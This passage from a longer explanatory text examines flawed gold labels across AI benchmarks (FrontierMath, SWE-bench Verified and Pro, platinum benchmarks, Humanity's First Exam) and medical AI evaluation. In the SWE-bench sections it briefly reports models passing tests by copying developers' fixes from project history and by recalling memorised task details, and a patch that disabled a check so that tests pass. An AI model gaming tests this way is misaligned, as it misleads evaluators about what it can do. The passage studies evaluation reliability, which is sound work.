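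Several models that arrive at the same twelve-digit number on FrontierMath have not done so by luck, as they could on a multiple-choice test, but they may still share a mistake. By October 2025, models had solved 165 problems, 140 of them in at least two of six groups of runs, which suggested to Epoch AI that the models had similar skills. One Tier 4 author thinks that models miss his problem because they make a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. When he met the problem in his own research, he had to try to prove the assumption, and he found that the truth was more subtle.

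A correct answer may also come with an incomplete argument. The number theorist Ken Ono gave a GPT-5.2 solution to his problem a generally favorable review but found its explanation somewhat lacking in rigor. Jay Pantone, who works in combinatorics, judged the solutions to two of his problems valid, though both used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. Such a shortcut may be enough to get the point, but one would also want the missing steps before overturning a gold label.

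Checking long derivations is slow and requires experts. Peer review of a typical proof takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems, found some first-round solutions nearly impossible to vet, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. For the second round, the organizers paid expert graders, who met at Harvard for two days.

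A program can do most of this work if the model writes its proof in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests AI systems this way on 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. A system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. The test has no gold labels because nobody knew the answers when it came out. In the first trials, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems with a budget of $300 per problem.

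Someone still has to translate each problem into Lean, and a mistake in the translation can change the problem. Suppose a conjecture concerns all positive integers but its formal version also includes zero. If the claim fails at zero, a model could correctly disprove the formal version without settling the original conjecture.

Formal checking matters more as models produce mathematics faster than people can read it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by one of its models, with results on 372 open problems. In less than a day, it withdrew three of them because of errors (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that another 14 proofs needed repairs, which they consider normal for work at the frontier. They found that 42% of the results came with a complete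 Lean proof. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

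## SWE-bench: human-approved tests that reject correct programs

A proof checker can certify a proof of the wrong statement, and coding benchmarks have a similar weakness. A computer runs each model's program against the same tests, but people wrote the tests, which may require something the task never mentions. The best-studied example is SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks in which AI models fix problems in real software.

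### How hidden tests score a program

The original benchmark, *SWE-bench* (2023), has 2,294 problems from 12 popular open-source Python projects. These projects keep their code on GitHub, a website where users report bugs and request features in posts called issues. A developer who solves an issue submits a pull request with the changed code and, for the problems in SWE-bench, tests of the change. The best model at the time, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems.

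A model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix. It writes a change, called a patch, without seeing the tests or the developer's fix (the "gold patch"). One group of tests fails on the old code and passes after the developer's fix. Another group passes both before and after the fix, and checks whether the model's patch broke something else. The model gets credit only if its patch passes every test in both groups.

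The gold label in SWE-bench is a set of tests instead of an answer. This suits programming, since many different programs can solve the same problem and good tests accept all of them. In Chisholm's terms, each label is a criterion for judging solutions to one problem. The tests can be too strict and reject correct programs, or too weak and accept incorrect ones. The developers who wrote them mostly wanted to check their own fix and had no reason to allow for every other way of writing it.

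### Screening by 93 developers

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that a function ignored its "copy" setting. The hidden test requires the program to warn, in exact words, that the setting is unused and will be removed in a later version. The developers chose that wording while discussing the pull request, so a model given only the user's report had almost no chance of matching it.

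OpenAI recruited 93 Python developers to find such tasks. They reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three developers rating each one from 0 to 3 on how vague its description was and how likely its tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any reviewer gave it a 2 or 3. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI picked 500 of the rest for SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of these, compared with 16% of the original benchmark.

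Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, estimated that only 5% to 10% of the 500 tasks were still faulty. They had inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems could solve, and judged 14 invalid. They were reassured that the projects' maintainers had approved every fix, but this approval shows only that the developer's fix was acceptable. It is little evidence of whether the tests would accept a different correct one.

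### The tasks that o3 kept failing

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, only six points higher than six months before. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI checked whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and another team rechecked any problem they reported.

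The audit found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. In 26, the tests checked for functions that the description did not mention. The other seven had miscellaneous problems.

One of the overly strict tests comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of it. The task is to make the diagrams show the types that programmers declare for their variables. The developer's fix includes a new function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, and the test file starts by importing a function of that name. If a model solves the problem but gives its function another name, or doesn't write a separate function, the import fails and the model gets no credit.

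The other kind of fault appears in a task from Sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Its function "nthroot_mod" finds whole numbers x for which xⁿ and a given number a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If a is a multiple of p, 0 is a solution, but the function left it out. The developer's pull request fixed this and two other issues in the function, and the tests cover all three. The model is given only the description of the missing zero. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that problem but failed the tests for the other two.

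The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because o3 had trouble with them. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified. The true share may be higher, because nobody audited the other 362 tasks. Since o3 regularly passed those, their tests must accept at least one solution, but they could still reject other correct ones.

The audit also does not show that most rejected programs were correct. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, asked maintainers of three of the projects to review 31 AI-written patches for 27 tasks, all of which had failed the tests. The maintainers found a valid patch for only one of the 27 tasks. This sample is small, and OpenAI's tasks were unusually difficult, but the two results are also compatible because a model can write a bad patch for a task with unfair tests.

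### Why 64 attempts revealed what three reviewers missed

The 2024 screening was strict. It removed about 1,160 tasks, and OpenAI admitted that the screening was probably too strict. Even if only half of those tasks deserved removal, the reviewers caught about 580 faulty tasks, roughly seven times the 82 that OpenAI later found. But the original set had so many faulty tasks that those the reviewers missed still made up at least 16% of the finished benchmark.

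Each of the 82 had nevertheless passed three reviewers, any one of whom could have removed it. To notice that a test is too strict, a reviewer has to think of a correct program that it would reject. "get_annotation" is a sensible name for a function, so someone reading the test may not consider that a correct program could lack a function with that name. The reviewers were also not necessarily experts in the project, though they had time to study its code.

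With 64 attempts at the same task, an engineer can examine actual alternative solutions instead of imagining them. If a program does what the issue asks but fails the tests because it lacks a name they expect, the task is unfair, and anyone can check this by running the program. Such evidence was scarce in 2024, when GPT-4o failed two-thirds of even the screened tasks and most failed patches were probably wrong. As with FrontierMath, the models' failures didn't provide much evidence about the labels until the models became good at the tasks.

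Some of the difference may come from stricter reviewing. The 2026 audit assigned twice as many engineers to each task and examined tasks already known to cause trouble, while the 2024 rules were designed to accept tasks with minor faults.

### Passing a test that should be almost impossible

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Its tests require a new parameter called "edit_only", which the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2. Django's release notes list it under 4.1, and OpenAI took the remark as a sign that the model had been trained on them. The model passed by using information about the developers' later change, which a programmer could not have got from the description alone.

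OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models for up to 15 turns per task to test what they had memorized. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their fixes. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one task's description and gold patch when given little more than the task's ID. This proves that the models had been trained on some of the benchmark, but it doesn't measure how much that raised their scores. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro.

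If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026, according to a summary of its system card on a page titled *SWE-bench*, so it must have passed at least 51 of the 82 in an average run. Some of these passes may have been good guesses, since o3 had failed the audited tasks often but not necessarily every time.

Anthropic had a Claude model estimate how likely it was that each patch had been memorized. Excluding the suspicious tasks shrank Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points, and Anthropic concluded that memorization was not the main reason for the improvement. This is reasonable evidence about the lead, but the check relied on signs such as copied code and comments. A model can pass some of the faulty tests by remembering a single name, which the check could miss.

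### Wrong programs that pass

Weak tests raise scores too. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined passing SWE-bench Verified patches from three AI tools. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developer changed in the pull request. When the researchers ran each project's full set of tests, 7.8% of these patches failed.

They also used a language model to write tests that would distinguish each AI patch from the developer's. On these tests, 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the developer's. A difference is not necessarily an error, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand and found 22 that were certainly wrong. They estimate that weak tests had raised the tools' scores by about six percentage points.

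In one task, Sympy raises an error that imaginary coordinates are not allowed when a user creates a point with the coordinates 1 and 2. This happens only when the user has turned off automatic evaluation. The developer corrected the check for imaginary numbers. The AI tool instead made Sympy skip the check whenever evaluation is off. This removes the false error and the tests pass, but Sympy now also accepts points with imaginary coordinates.

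*SWE-ABS* (2026) generated plausible but wrong patches and wrote tests to catch them. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that these tests rejected about 20% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. All 30 changed rank.

The maintainers who worked with METR applied a higher standard. They reviewed 296 AI patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them, and METR concluded that about half of the patches that pass the tests would not be good enough to merge. Many rejections concerned style or project conventions, which the tests do not cover. The maintainers were also inconsistent, accepting only 68% of the human fixes that their projects had merged, but METR's estimate accounts for this.

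### SWE-bench Pro and OpenAI's withdrawn recommendation

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes how people at Scale AI had tried to prevent unfair tests. They wrote a list of requirements for each task and, where it mattered, the names of the functions that the tests expect. Such a list would have solved the problem with "get_annotation". Reviewers also checked the tests and dropped those that were irrelevant or too broad. The benchmark has 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public.

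Leading models' scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of these tasks, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, running tests and inspecting the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all 731). A separate review, with five engineers on each of the 286 flagged tasks, found 249 broken tasks (34.1% of all 731).

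Some tests were too strict, others enforced requirements that nobody could reasonably infer from the description, and some descriptions were misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions a task whose description specifies one space where the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

The engineers judged the tasks more harshly than the agents did, especially for weak tests. They chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. One possible reason is that failed attempts draw attention to tests that are too strict, while a weak test produces no failure to investigate. The two reviews were not fully independent, because the engineers could consult the automatic analysis after forming their own opinion. The engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so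 faults among the other 445 would raise both figures.

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. It had an interest in the result because the benchmark tests its own models. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that the audit came out in the same week as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model. The Decoder adds that OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored 31 points on SWE-bench Pro in one company's index, compared with 64 to 84 on the index's other tests.

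Others had found similar problems, though. In May 2026, the startup Datacurve ran ten model configurations on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks and had a language model judge the patches. According to VentureBeat, the tests gave the wrong verdict about a third of the time, rejecting correct solutions in 24% of cases and accepting wrong ones in 8.5%. Datacurve was launching a rival benchmark, so it had a stake too, and its judge may have made mistakes. But it chose its tasks at random rather than picking suspicious ones.

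Datacurve also found that models could look up the answer during the test, because the files they could open included the project's history, which contained the developer's fix. About 18% of Claude Opus 4.7's passes in the sample, and 25% of Claude Opus 4.6's, came from copying the fix.

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset. *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, released in October 2026, is a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro with 642 tasks. Its makers reviewed all 731 public tasks in the original, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours deciding whether the faults flagged by AI agents were real. They checked each repair by blind re-implementation, solving the task again without seeing the reference solution. If the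 tests reject a correct program written this way, they are still too strict.

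## Questions people find easy: where the human answer stands

Engineers had to run programs and read code to decide whether a SWE-bench test was fair, but any attentive person can count the steaming mugs in a photograph in seconds. If a capable model gets a question like this wrong and the label is clear, hardly anyone would side with the model. Such questions are the best argument for starting from particular human judgments.

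### Fifteen old tests, cleaned

Developers tend to retire a benchmark once scores level off at around 90% to 95%, and they attribute the remaining errors to bad labels. Vendrow and colleagues, whose cleaned version of GSM8K came up earlier, revised samples from 15 such benchmarks to find out how many of those errors were the models' own. The benchmarks covered arithmetic, logic, tables, reading comprehension, pronouns and photographs. A perfect score should be possible on the revised "platinum" versions.

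The researchers gave each question to several leading models and read every question where at least one model disagreed with the answer key. If only the key was wrong, they corrected it. For example, one problem mentions 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags of cookies there are, but the original key says 2. They dropped questions that were themselves faulty, such as a problem about cows that mentions ten stalls in one sentence and twenty in the next.

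The researchers dropped 662 of the original 3,662 questions, leaving 3,000. More than half of the dropped questions (352) came from VQA v2.0, a test about photographs. It includes questions that sound easy but are impossible to answer from the picture, such as whether the people in it know each other. Some clear questions were dropped too, because the questions came in pairs and an ambiguous picture disqualified both. The researchers also dropped 310 (10%) of the 3,062 text questions and corrected the answers to 26.

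The effect on scores differed greatly from test to test:

| Test | Questions | Dropped | Corrected | Average errors per model, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (reading) | 250 | 66 | 6 | 26.4 | 2.3 |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading) | 250 | 86 | 4 | 56.2 | 9.9 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 300 | 27 | 3 | 18.8 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 300 | 26 | 1 | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| Winograd (pronouns) | 200 | 5 | 0 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
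| MMLU high school math | 270 | 2 | 0 | 20.5 | 19.5 |

Across all 14 text tests, the average model made 216 errors before the cleaning and 81 after it, so bad questions and labels had caused a little over 60% of the apparent failures. Bad labels explained the leftover errors on HotpotQA but few of those on Winograd.

As with the ImageNet reviews, checking only the questions that models missed favors the models. The 81 errors remained despite this bias, so most of them are probably real model errors.

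### What models missed in January 2025

In one Winograd question, someone who can't find a spoon stirs coffee with a pen, which turns out to be a bad idea "because it got full of ink". The model must decide whether "it" refers to the pen or the coffee. Most of the 24 models and settings that Vendrow and colleagues tested chose the pen, including OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3.

A GSM8K problem says that Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests won't come. She invites 16 friends, and bags cost $2 each. She needs 12 bags, so the answer key says $24. Ten models answered $18, which you get if you subtract the quarter of guests who won't come twice. Anyone can redo the multiplication and see that the key is right, though agreement among ten models would normally be a good reason to suspect it.

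Sometimes a model's own working was enough to show the mistake. Claude 3.5 Sonnet divided 4,422 students by 6 seats per bus and got exactly 737, then rounded up to 738, reasoning that a school cannot hire a fraction of a bus. It made this error on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. Other models, asked which of two events happened second, correctly identified the first and then gave it as the answer. Three models failed more than 85% of the 100 questions the researchers generated to test this, though guessing would have got half right.

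A few of the platinum labels are easier to dispute. In one SQuAD2.0 passage, contractors have utility lines marked before digging a foundation, to avoid damaging them. The question is what digging a foundation prevents damage to. It is labeled unanswerable from the passage, since the damage is prevented by marking the lines rather than by digging. Twenty of the 24 models and settings answered "utility lines" or something close to it. The label is right if the question is read literally, but a person who assumed the question was badly phrased might well give the same answer as those models.

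All these results are from January 2025, when the best performer, o1 at its highest setting, made 13 errors on the 2,752 text questions. A newer test of equally simple questions better shows how models perform now.

### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. Of these, 316 include an image and 228 are text only. One image question shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word.

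The researchers began with embarrassing model failures that people had posted on X and Reddit. They sorted these into basic skills, such as counting objects and following rules, and wrote new questions for each skill. A question had to test a single skill, be easy to explain, require no special knowledge and make a leading model look absurd if it failed. At least one of five models also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries.

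Each accepted question was the basis for a family of four. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the other three change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. To pass a family, a model has to answer all four questions correctly in each of four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but passed 85.8% of the families on average. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, answering 97.8% of the questions correctly on a single try and passing 92.4% of the families. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5% of the families, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6%.

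If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were scattered at random, it would have passed about 70% of the families (0.978 to the power of 16). It passed 92.4%, so its mistakes must cluster in a small number of families, which makes them easier to work around.

Small error rates matter more when a model performs many steps on its own. Rojas (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that a model with such scores could still fail most multi-step tasks. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of getting 23 steps in a row right is just under half.

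Repeating a question also tests a model without relying on the label. If a model counts four mugs on one attempt and five on the next, at least one of its answers is wrong. Consistency alone does not show that a model is right, since it can give the same wrong answer every time. Comparing answers across a family of question variations does require labels, because the right answer may differ between variations.

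Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Models misjudged positions, directions or paths in 31% of cases and miscounted objects in 23%. Since 58% of the questions have an image, models were about twice as likely to get a question wrong if it had an image. More reasoning time also helped much less with perception than with text. The best models now have much less trouble with simple text questions, like the one about the coffee, than with pictures.

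### Are the exam's own labels right?

Like Humanity's Last Exam, this benchmark kept only questions that models failed, but its screen was much looser because one failure in up to 20 attempts was enough to keep a question. A looser screen lets through more sound questions, so wrong labels make up a smaller share of the questions kept.

According to Faisal, at least three of four independent raters answered correctly for each seed question in the final set. Suppose the writer of a question miscounted the mugs, and each rater has a 20% chance of making the same mistake. The chance that at least three of the four match the wrong label is then 2.7%. If the label is right and each rater has a 90% chance of answering correctly, the question passes 95% of the time.

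The raters checked only the seed questions, which make up a quarter of the exam, and someone can make a new mistake when changing a seed's objects or layout. Even the seeds were not trivial. The raters averaged 90.8%, and since at most one of the four could miss any surviving question, about 37% of the seeds must have received one wrong answer each. Some of the wording is also vague. In one sample question, people have to count the mugs "in the forefront" that have no steam rising from them, and they may disagree about where the forefront ends.

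GPT-6.2 Astra's answers differed from the labels 2.2% of the time, equivalent to about 12 of the 544 questions. So at most about 12 labels can be wrong, apart from any mistakes the model shares. But a single wrong label can make a correct model fail a whole family. Astra failed about 10 families, so about 10 wrong labels, one in each of those families, could in principle explain all of its failures.

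Label errors could not explain most of the other models' failures. Gemini 4 Carbon failed about 26 families, so Astra must have passed at least 16 of them. In those families, Astra matched every label on every attempt, which would be unlikely if the labels were wrong. Label errors might therefore account for much of the best model's shortfall, but for less than half of Carbon's and very little of the weakest model's.

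Anyone can check the labels on the 112 public questions by looking at the pictures again, so faulty ones should be easy to find. Google keeps the other 432 questions private so that developers can't train on them, which means outsiders can't check about four-fifths of the labels.

### Moore's hand and the coffee mugs

The question about the pen is like Chisholm's example of Moore raising his hand. Anyone who understands the sentence knows that the coffee got full of ink, and is more sure of that than of any general claim about how well a model understands English. Kelly and colleagues note that models that have reached gold-medal level in programming still fail on elementary tasks. If a defender of the model argues that a system this capable is unlikely to be wrong about a few mugs, someone looking at the picture can reply, as Moore might have, that the model is wrong about them, so being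 good at programming must not guarantee being good at counting.

This reply depends on looking carefully. The raters' 90.8% is lower than the single-try scores of the five best models. Suppose that one rater and GPT-6.2 Astra give different answers to the same question, that one of them is right, and that each makes mistakes independently at their average rate. The model is then right about 82% of the time:

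(0.978 × 0.092) / (0.978 × 0.092 + 0.022 × 0.908) ≈ 0.82

The estimate is rough, and both error rates depend on the labels being correct. Still, a single hurried answer from a person is a poor reason to overrule the best models, even on easy questions. The human answer deserves more trust when people can look for as long as they like, as Moore could with his hand, and can count the mugs again, point to each one and get others to check.

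The way the researchers chose the questions also favored people. They kept questions that a model had gotten wrong, and they included a seed in the final set only if at least three of four raters got it right. They would have excluded a question that half the raters got wrong and every model got right. The exam can therefore show that there are simple questions on which people are right and models are wrong, but not how common they are. For the same reason, 96% to 98% probably understates how often the best models are right about everyday questions.

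Success or failure on such questions is also weak evidence of how well a model does expert work, such as contract law or judging how long an opened ampule remains usable. The hardest platinum questions are high school mathematics, which Vendrow and colleagues could check without outside help. They expect similar tests of expert work to need expensive labels from specialists.

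## Medicine: expert opinion, later outcomes and graded answers

Two experienced radiologists can study the same mammogram for as long as they like and still disagree about whether it shows cancer. A test that uses one radiologist's reading as the gold label measures how often a model agrees with that radiologist. For some diseases, researchers can get a better label by testing tissue or waiting to see what happens to the patient.

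### Five accurate tools that disappointed a hospital

*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) describes 11 months of fieldwork in the radiology department of a large US hospital. The researchers followed 23 managers, most of whom also read scans, as they assessed five AI tools.

The developers had reported high accuracy for all five tools, usually as an AUC, the probability that a tool scores a randomly chosen diseased case higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The mammogram tool had an AUC of 0.93, 0.11 higher than the radiologists', and the bone-age tool had 0.989. The hospital then tested the tools on its own cases, using labels from its own radiologists, and none met expectations.

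| Tool | Developers' labels | Hospital's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Bone age | average of three radiologists | average of two radiologists |
| Brain tumor outlines | one of four experts, approved by a neuroradiologist | one neuroradiologist |
| Chest X-ray triage | four radiologists | consensus of two radiologists |
| Mammogram | biopsy results | mostly one radiologist |
| Breast ultrasound | biopsy, or a physician's diagnosis after a year | mostly one radiologist |

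Doctors use bone age to manage growth disorders in children. A radiologist compares an X-ray of the child's hand with an atlas of standard images, finds the closest match, and decides whether the result is normal for the child's actual age. The tool was meant to take over this tedious job, but its answers often differed from those of the hospital's radiologists. The managers first suspected that it had learned a different standard, since hospitals use different atlases and methods. Then they realized they did not know how often their own radiologists agreed with one another, or with themselves on a second reading. "I have no idea how good we [experts] are", one manager said. No further test reveals a child's true bone age, so they could not tell whether the tool or the labels were wrong.

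Lebovitz and colleagues explain the disappointment by distinguishing know-what, the recorded verdict (such as "malignant"), from know-how, the way experts reach and revise that verdict. Experts may order another kind of scan, consider the patient's history or ask a colleague, but the labels recorded only the verdict. In the study behind the mammogram tool, radiologists saw only the current images, so that they and the tool had the same information. In ordinary practice, failing to look at a patient's earlier mammograms counts as malpractice. The tool may therefore have outperformed radiologists partly because they couldn't see the earlier mammograms they would normally check.

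The criticism of expert labels applies less to the two breast tools, because their developers had used biopsies. The hospital checked the tools against a weaker standard, so a mismatch could easily mean that the radiologist was wrong. One manager said that radiologists had often been wrong when they disagreed with the mammogram tool, and that the tool had often been wrong too.

The managers continued with three of the five tools without establishing their accuracy. They thought their existing way of measuring brain tumors was so poor that even a flawed tool would be an improvement, and they thought much the same about bone age. The chest tool would only move urgent cases up the queue, and radiologists would still make every diagnosis. The managers could accept some false alarms as long as the tool didn't miss urgent cases.

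### From one reader to the patient's later course

One reader's opinion is the weakest of the common reference standards. Lebovitz and colleagues cite an estimate that radiologists miss up to 12% of US breast cancers on the initial mammogram. A panel is better because its members can catch one another's mistakes, but they look at the same image and have similar training, so they may all overlook the same thing.

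In a biopsy, a doctor removes some cells and a pathologist examines them under a microscope. This adds new evidence, but the result is still a person's reading. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites research in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached only 75.3% agreement, and 48% for atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not clearly cancerous.

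A patient's later health is usually the strongest standard for judging a diagnosis, especially when doctors have declared the patient healthy. Researchers often combine it with biopsies. In mammography studies, for example, they biopsy suspicious findings and follow the other women for a year or more, since nobody would biopsy thousands of women with normal mammograms.

Suppose a model flags a mammogram that a radiologist considers normal. If a second radiologist agrees with the first, the model's defenders can reply that both missed the same faint sign. But if a tumor appears in that spot eight months later, the evidence comes from neither the model nor the radiologists. This avoids Chisholm's circle, at least for this patient, because nobody has to decide beforehand whose method to trust.

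Researchers can also look for new evidence right away. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a trial that invited women whose mammograms radiologists had passed but an AI tool had scored in the top 6.9% for risk. The researchers then randomly chose which of the women who agreed to take part would get an MRI scan and which would not.

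The choice of standard can change the verdict on a model. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a mammography model. The newer version gave its highest risk score to more of the cancers that doctors had detected through screening (93.5%, up from 87.1%), but not to more of those found only after a normal screening result (44.5%, compared with 45.0%).

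Later outcomes can also mislead. A patient who is told they are healthy and never returns may have been healthy, may have recovered from an illness the doctor missed, or may have gotten worse and gone elsewhere. And because doctors mostly biopsy suspicious findings, a cancer that everyone overlooks is not counted unless someone follows up with the patient.

A later cancer does not prove that someone misread the earlier image. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the mammograms of 119 women who developed breast cancer after a normal screening result. Even in hindsight, they saw nothing abnormal in 82 of the 119 cases (68.9%).

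The opposite problem is overdiagnosis, the detection of disease that would never have caused harm. Some cancers grow so slowly that the patient would die of something else first. A biopsy can confirm that such a tumor is cancer, but once doctors treat it, nobody can find out whether it would have caused harm. A model that finds many harmless cancers will score well when graded against biopsy results without helping patients.

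### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) used a later outcome as its main measure. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe.

In the other group, a program called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, after their own reading, turned on marks showing what the program had flagged as suspicious.

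*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening, which the researchers had confirmed from pathology reports. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years.

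| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI support, radiologists found 29% more cancers, did 44% fewer readings and raised almost the same number of false alarms. The extra cancers could have been harmless. Reassuringly, each group had three low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, a type that adds to overdiagnosis.

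If AI support helped radiologists catch dangerous cancers earlier, fewer should have appeared between screenings. The rate of these interval cancers was 12% lower in the AI group, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had set out to show that AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and they narrowly succeeded, but they did not show that it was better. The difference was 11 cases and could easily be due to chance, although Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases" in *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

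The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it is harder to interpret than it looks, because each extra cancer found at screening raises sensitivity whether or not it was dangerous. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the number of interval cancers. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%.

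Women were randomly assigned to two groups of almost equal size, so about the same number in each should have had cancer. But doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Part of the difference of 65 is probably due to cancers in the control group that later screenings will find. Some may also be due to chance, or to cancers in the AI group that would never have caused harm. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

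MASAI tested radiologists reading mammograms with AI support, not the program alone. The program, Transpara, placed 655 mammograms in its "extra-high risk" category, and the researchers told radiologists to recall every woman in this group unless the result was an obvious false alarm. The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of them. If they had recalled them all, about 400 more women would have had further tests. The low number of false alarms therefore depended on radiologists being free to overrule the program.

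Doctors may also fail to benefit from a model that does well on its own. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. But there were no later outcomes to confirm these scores.

### How physicians grade a chatbot's advice

Evaluators usually rely on doctors' judgment of a chatbot's advice because no test like a biopsy can show whether the advice was good. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, has 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own criteria written by physicians, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025).

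Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to running the benchmark, explains the scoring with an example. A woman with diabetes is about to start insulin and is afraid of needles. A reply earns 7 points for explaining how to monitor her safety, 6 for addressing her fear, 5 for explaining why she needs insulin and 4 for telling her to consult her doctor about doses. It loses 8 points for inventing medical information and 2 for being too technical. A language model decides whether the reply meets each criterion, and the score is the total divided by the maximum of 22. A reply that ignored her fear but was otherwise perfect would score 16/22, or 73%. If it also invented medical information, it would score 8/22, or 36%.

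As in SWE-bench, the label is a set of criteria instead of an answer, and good replies can fail criteria that are too narrow. Physicians who answered without AI scored 0.13 out of 1, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.60. Perhaps o3 gives better advice in writing than physicians do. But 39% of the criteria concern completeness, so a doctor's short reply could be sound and still earn few points.

To check the automatic grading, OpenAI collected 60,896 judgments from 186 physicians on whether particular replies met particular criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed these judgments, which cover 29,511 cases, typically with two physicians each. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They judged the criterion met 77% of the time, and two people who said yes at random that often would disagree in about 35% of cases. The physicians' disagreement rate was lower, but not by a wide margin, even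 though the analysis covered only 34 criteria that physicians had already agreed were important.

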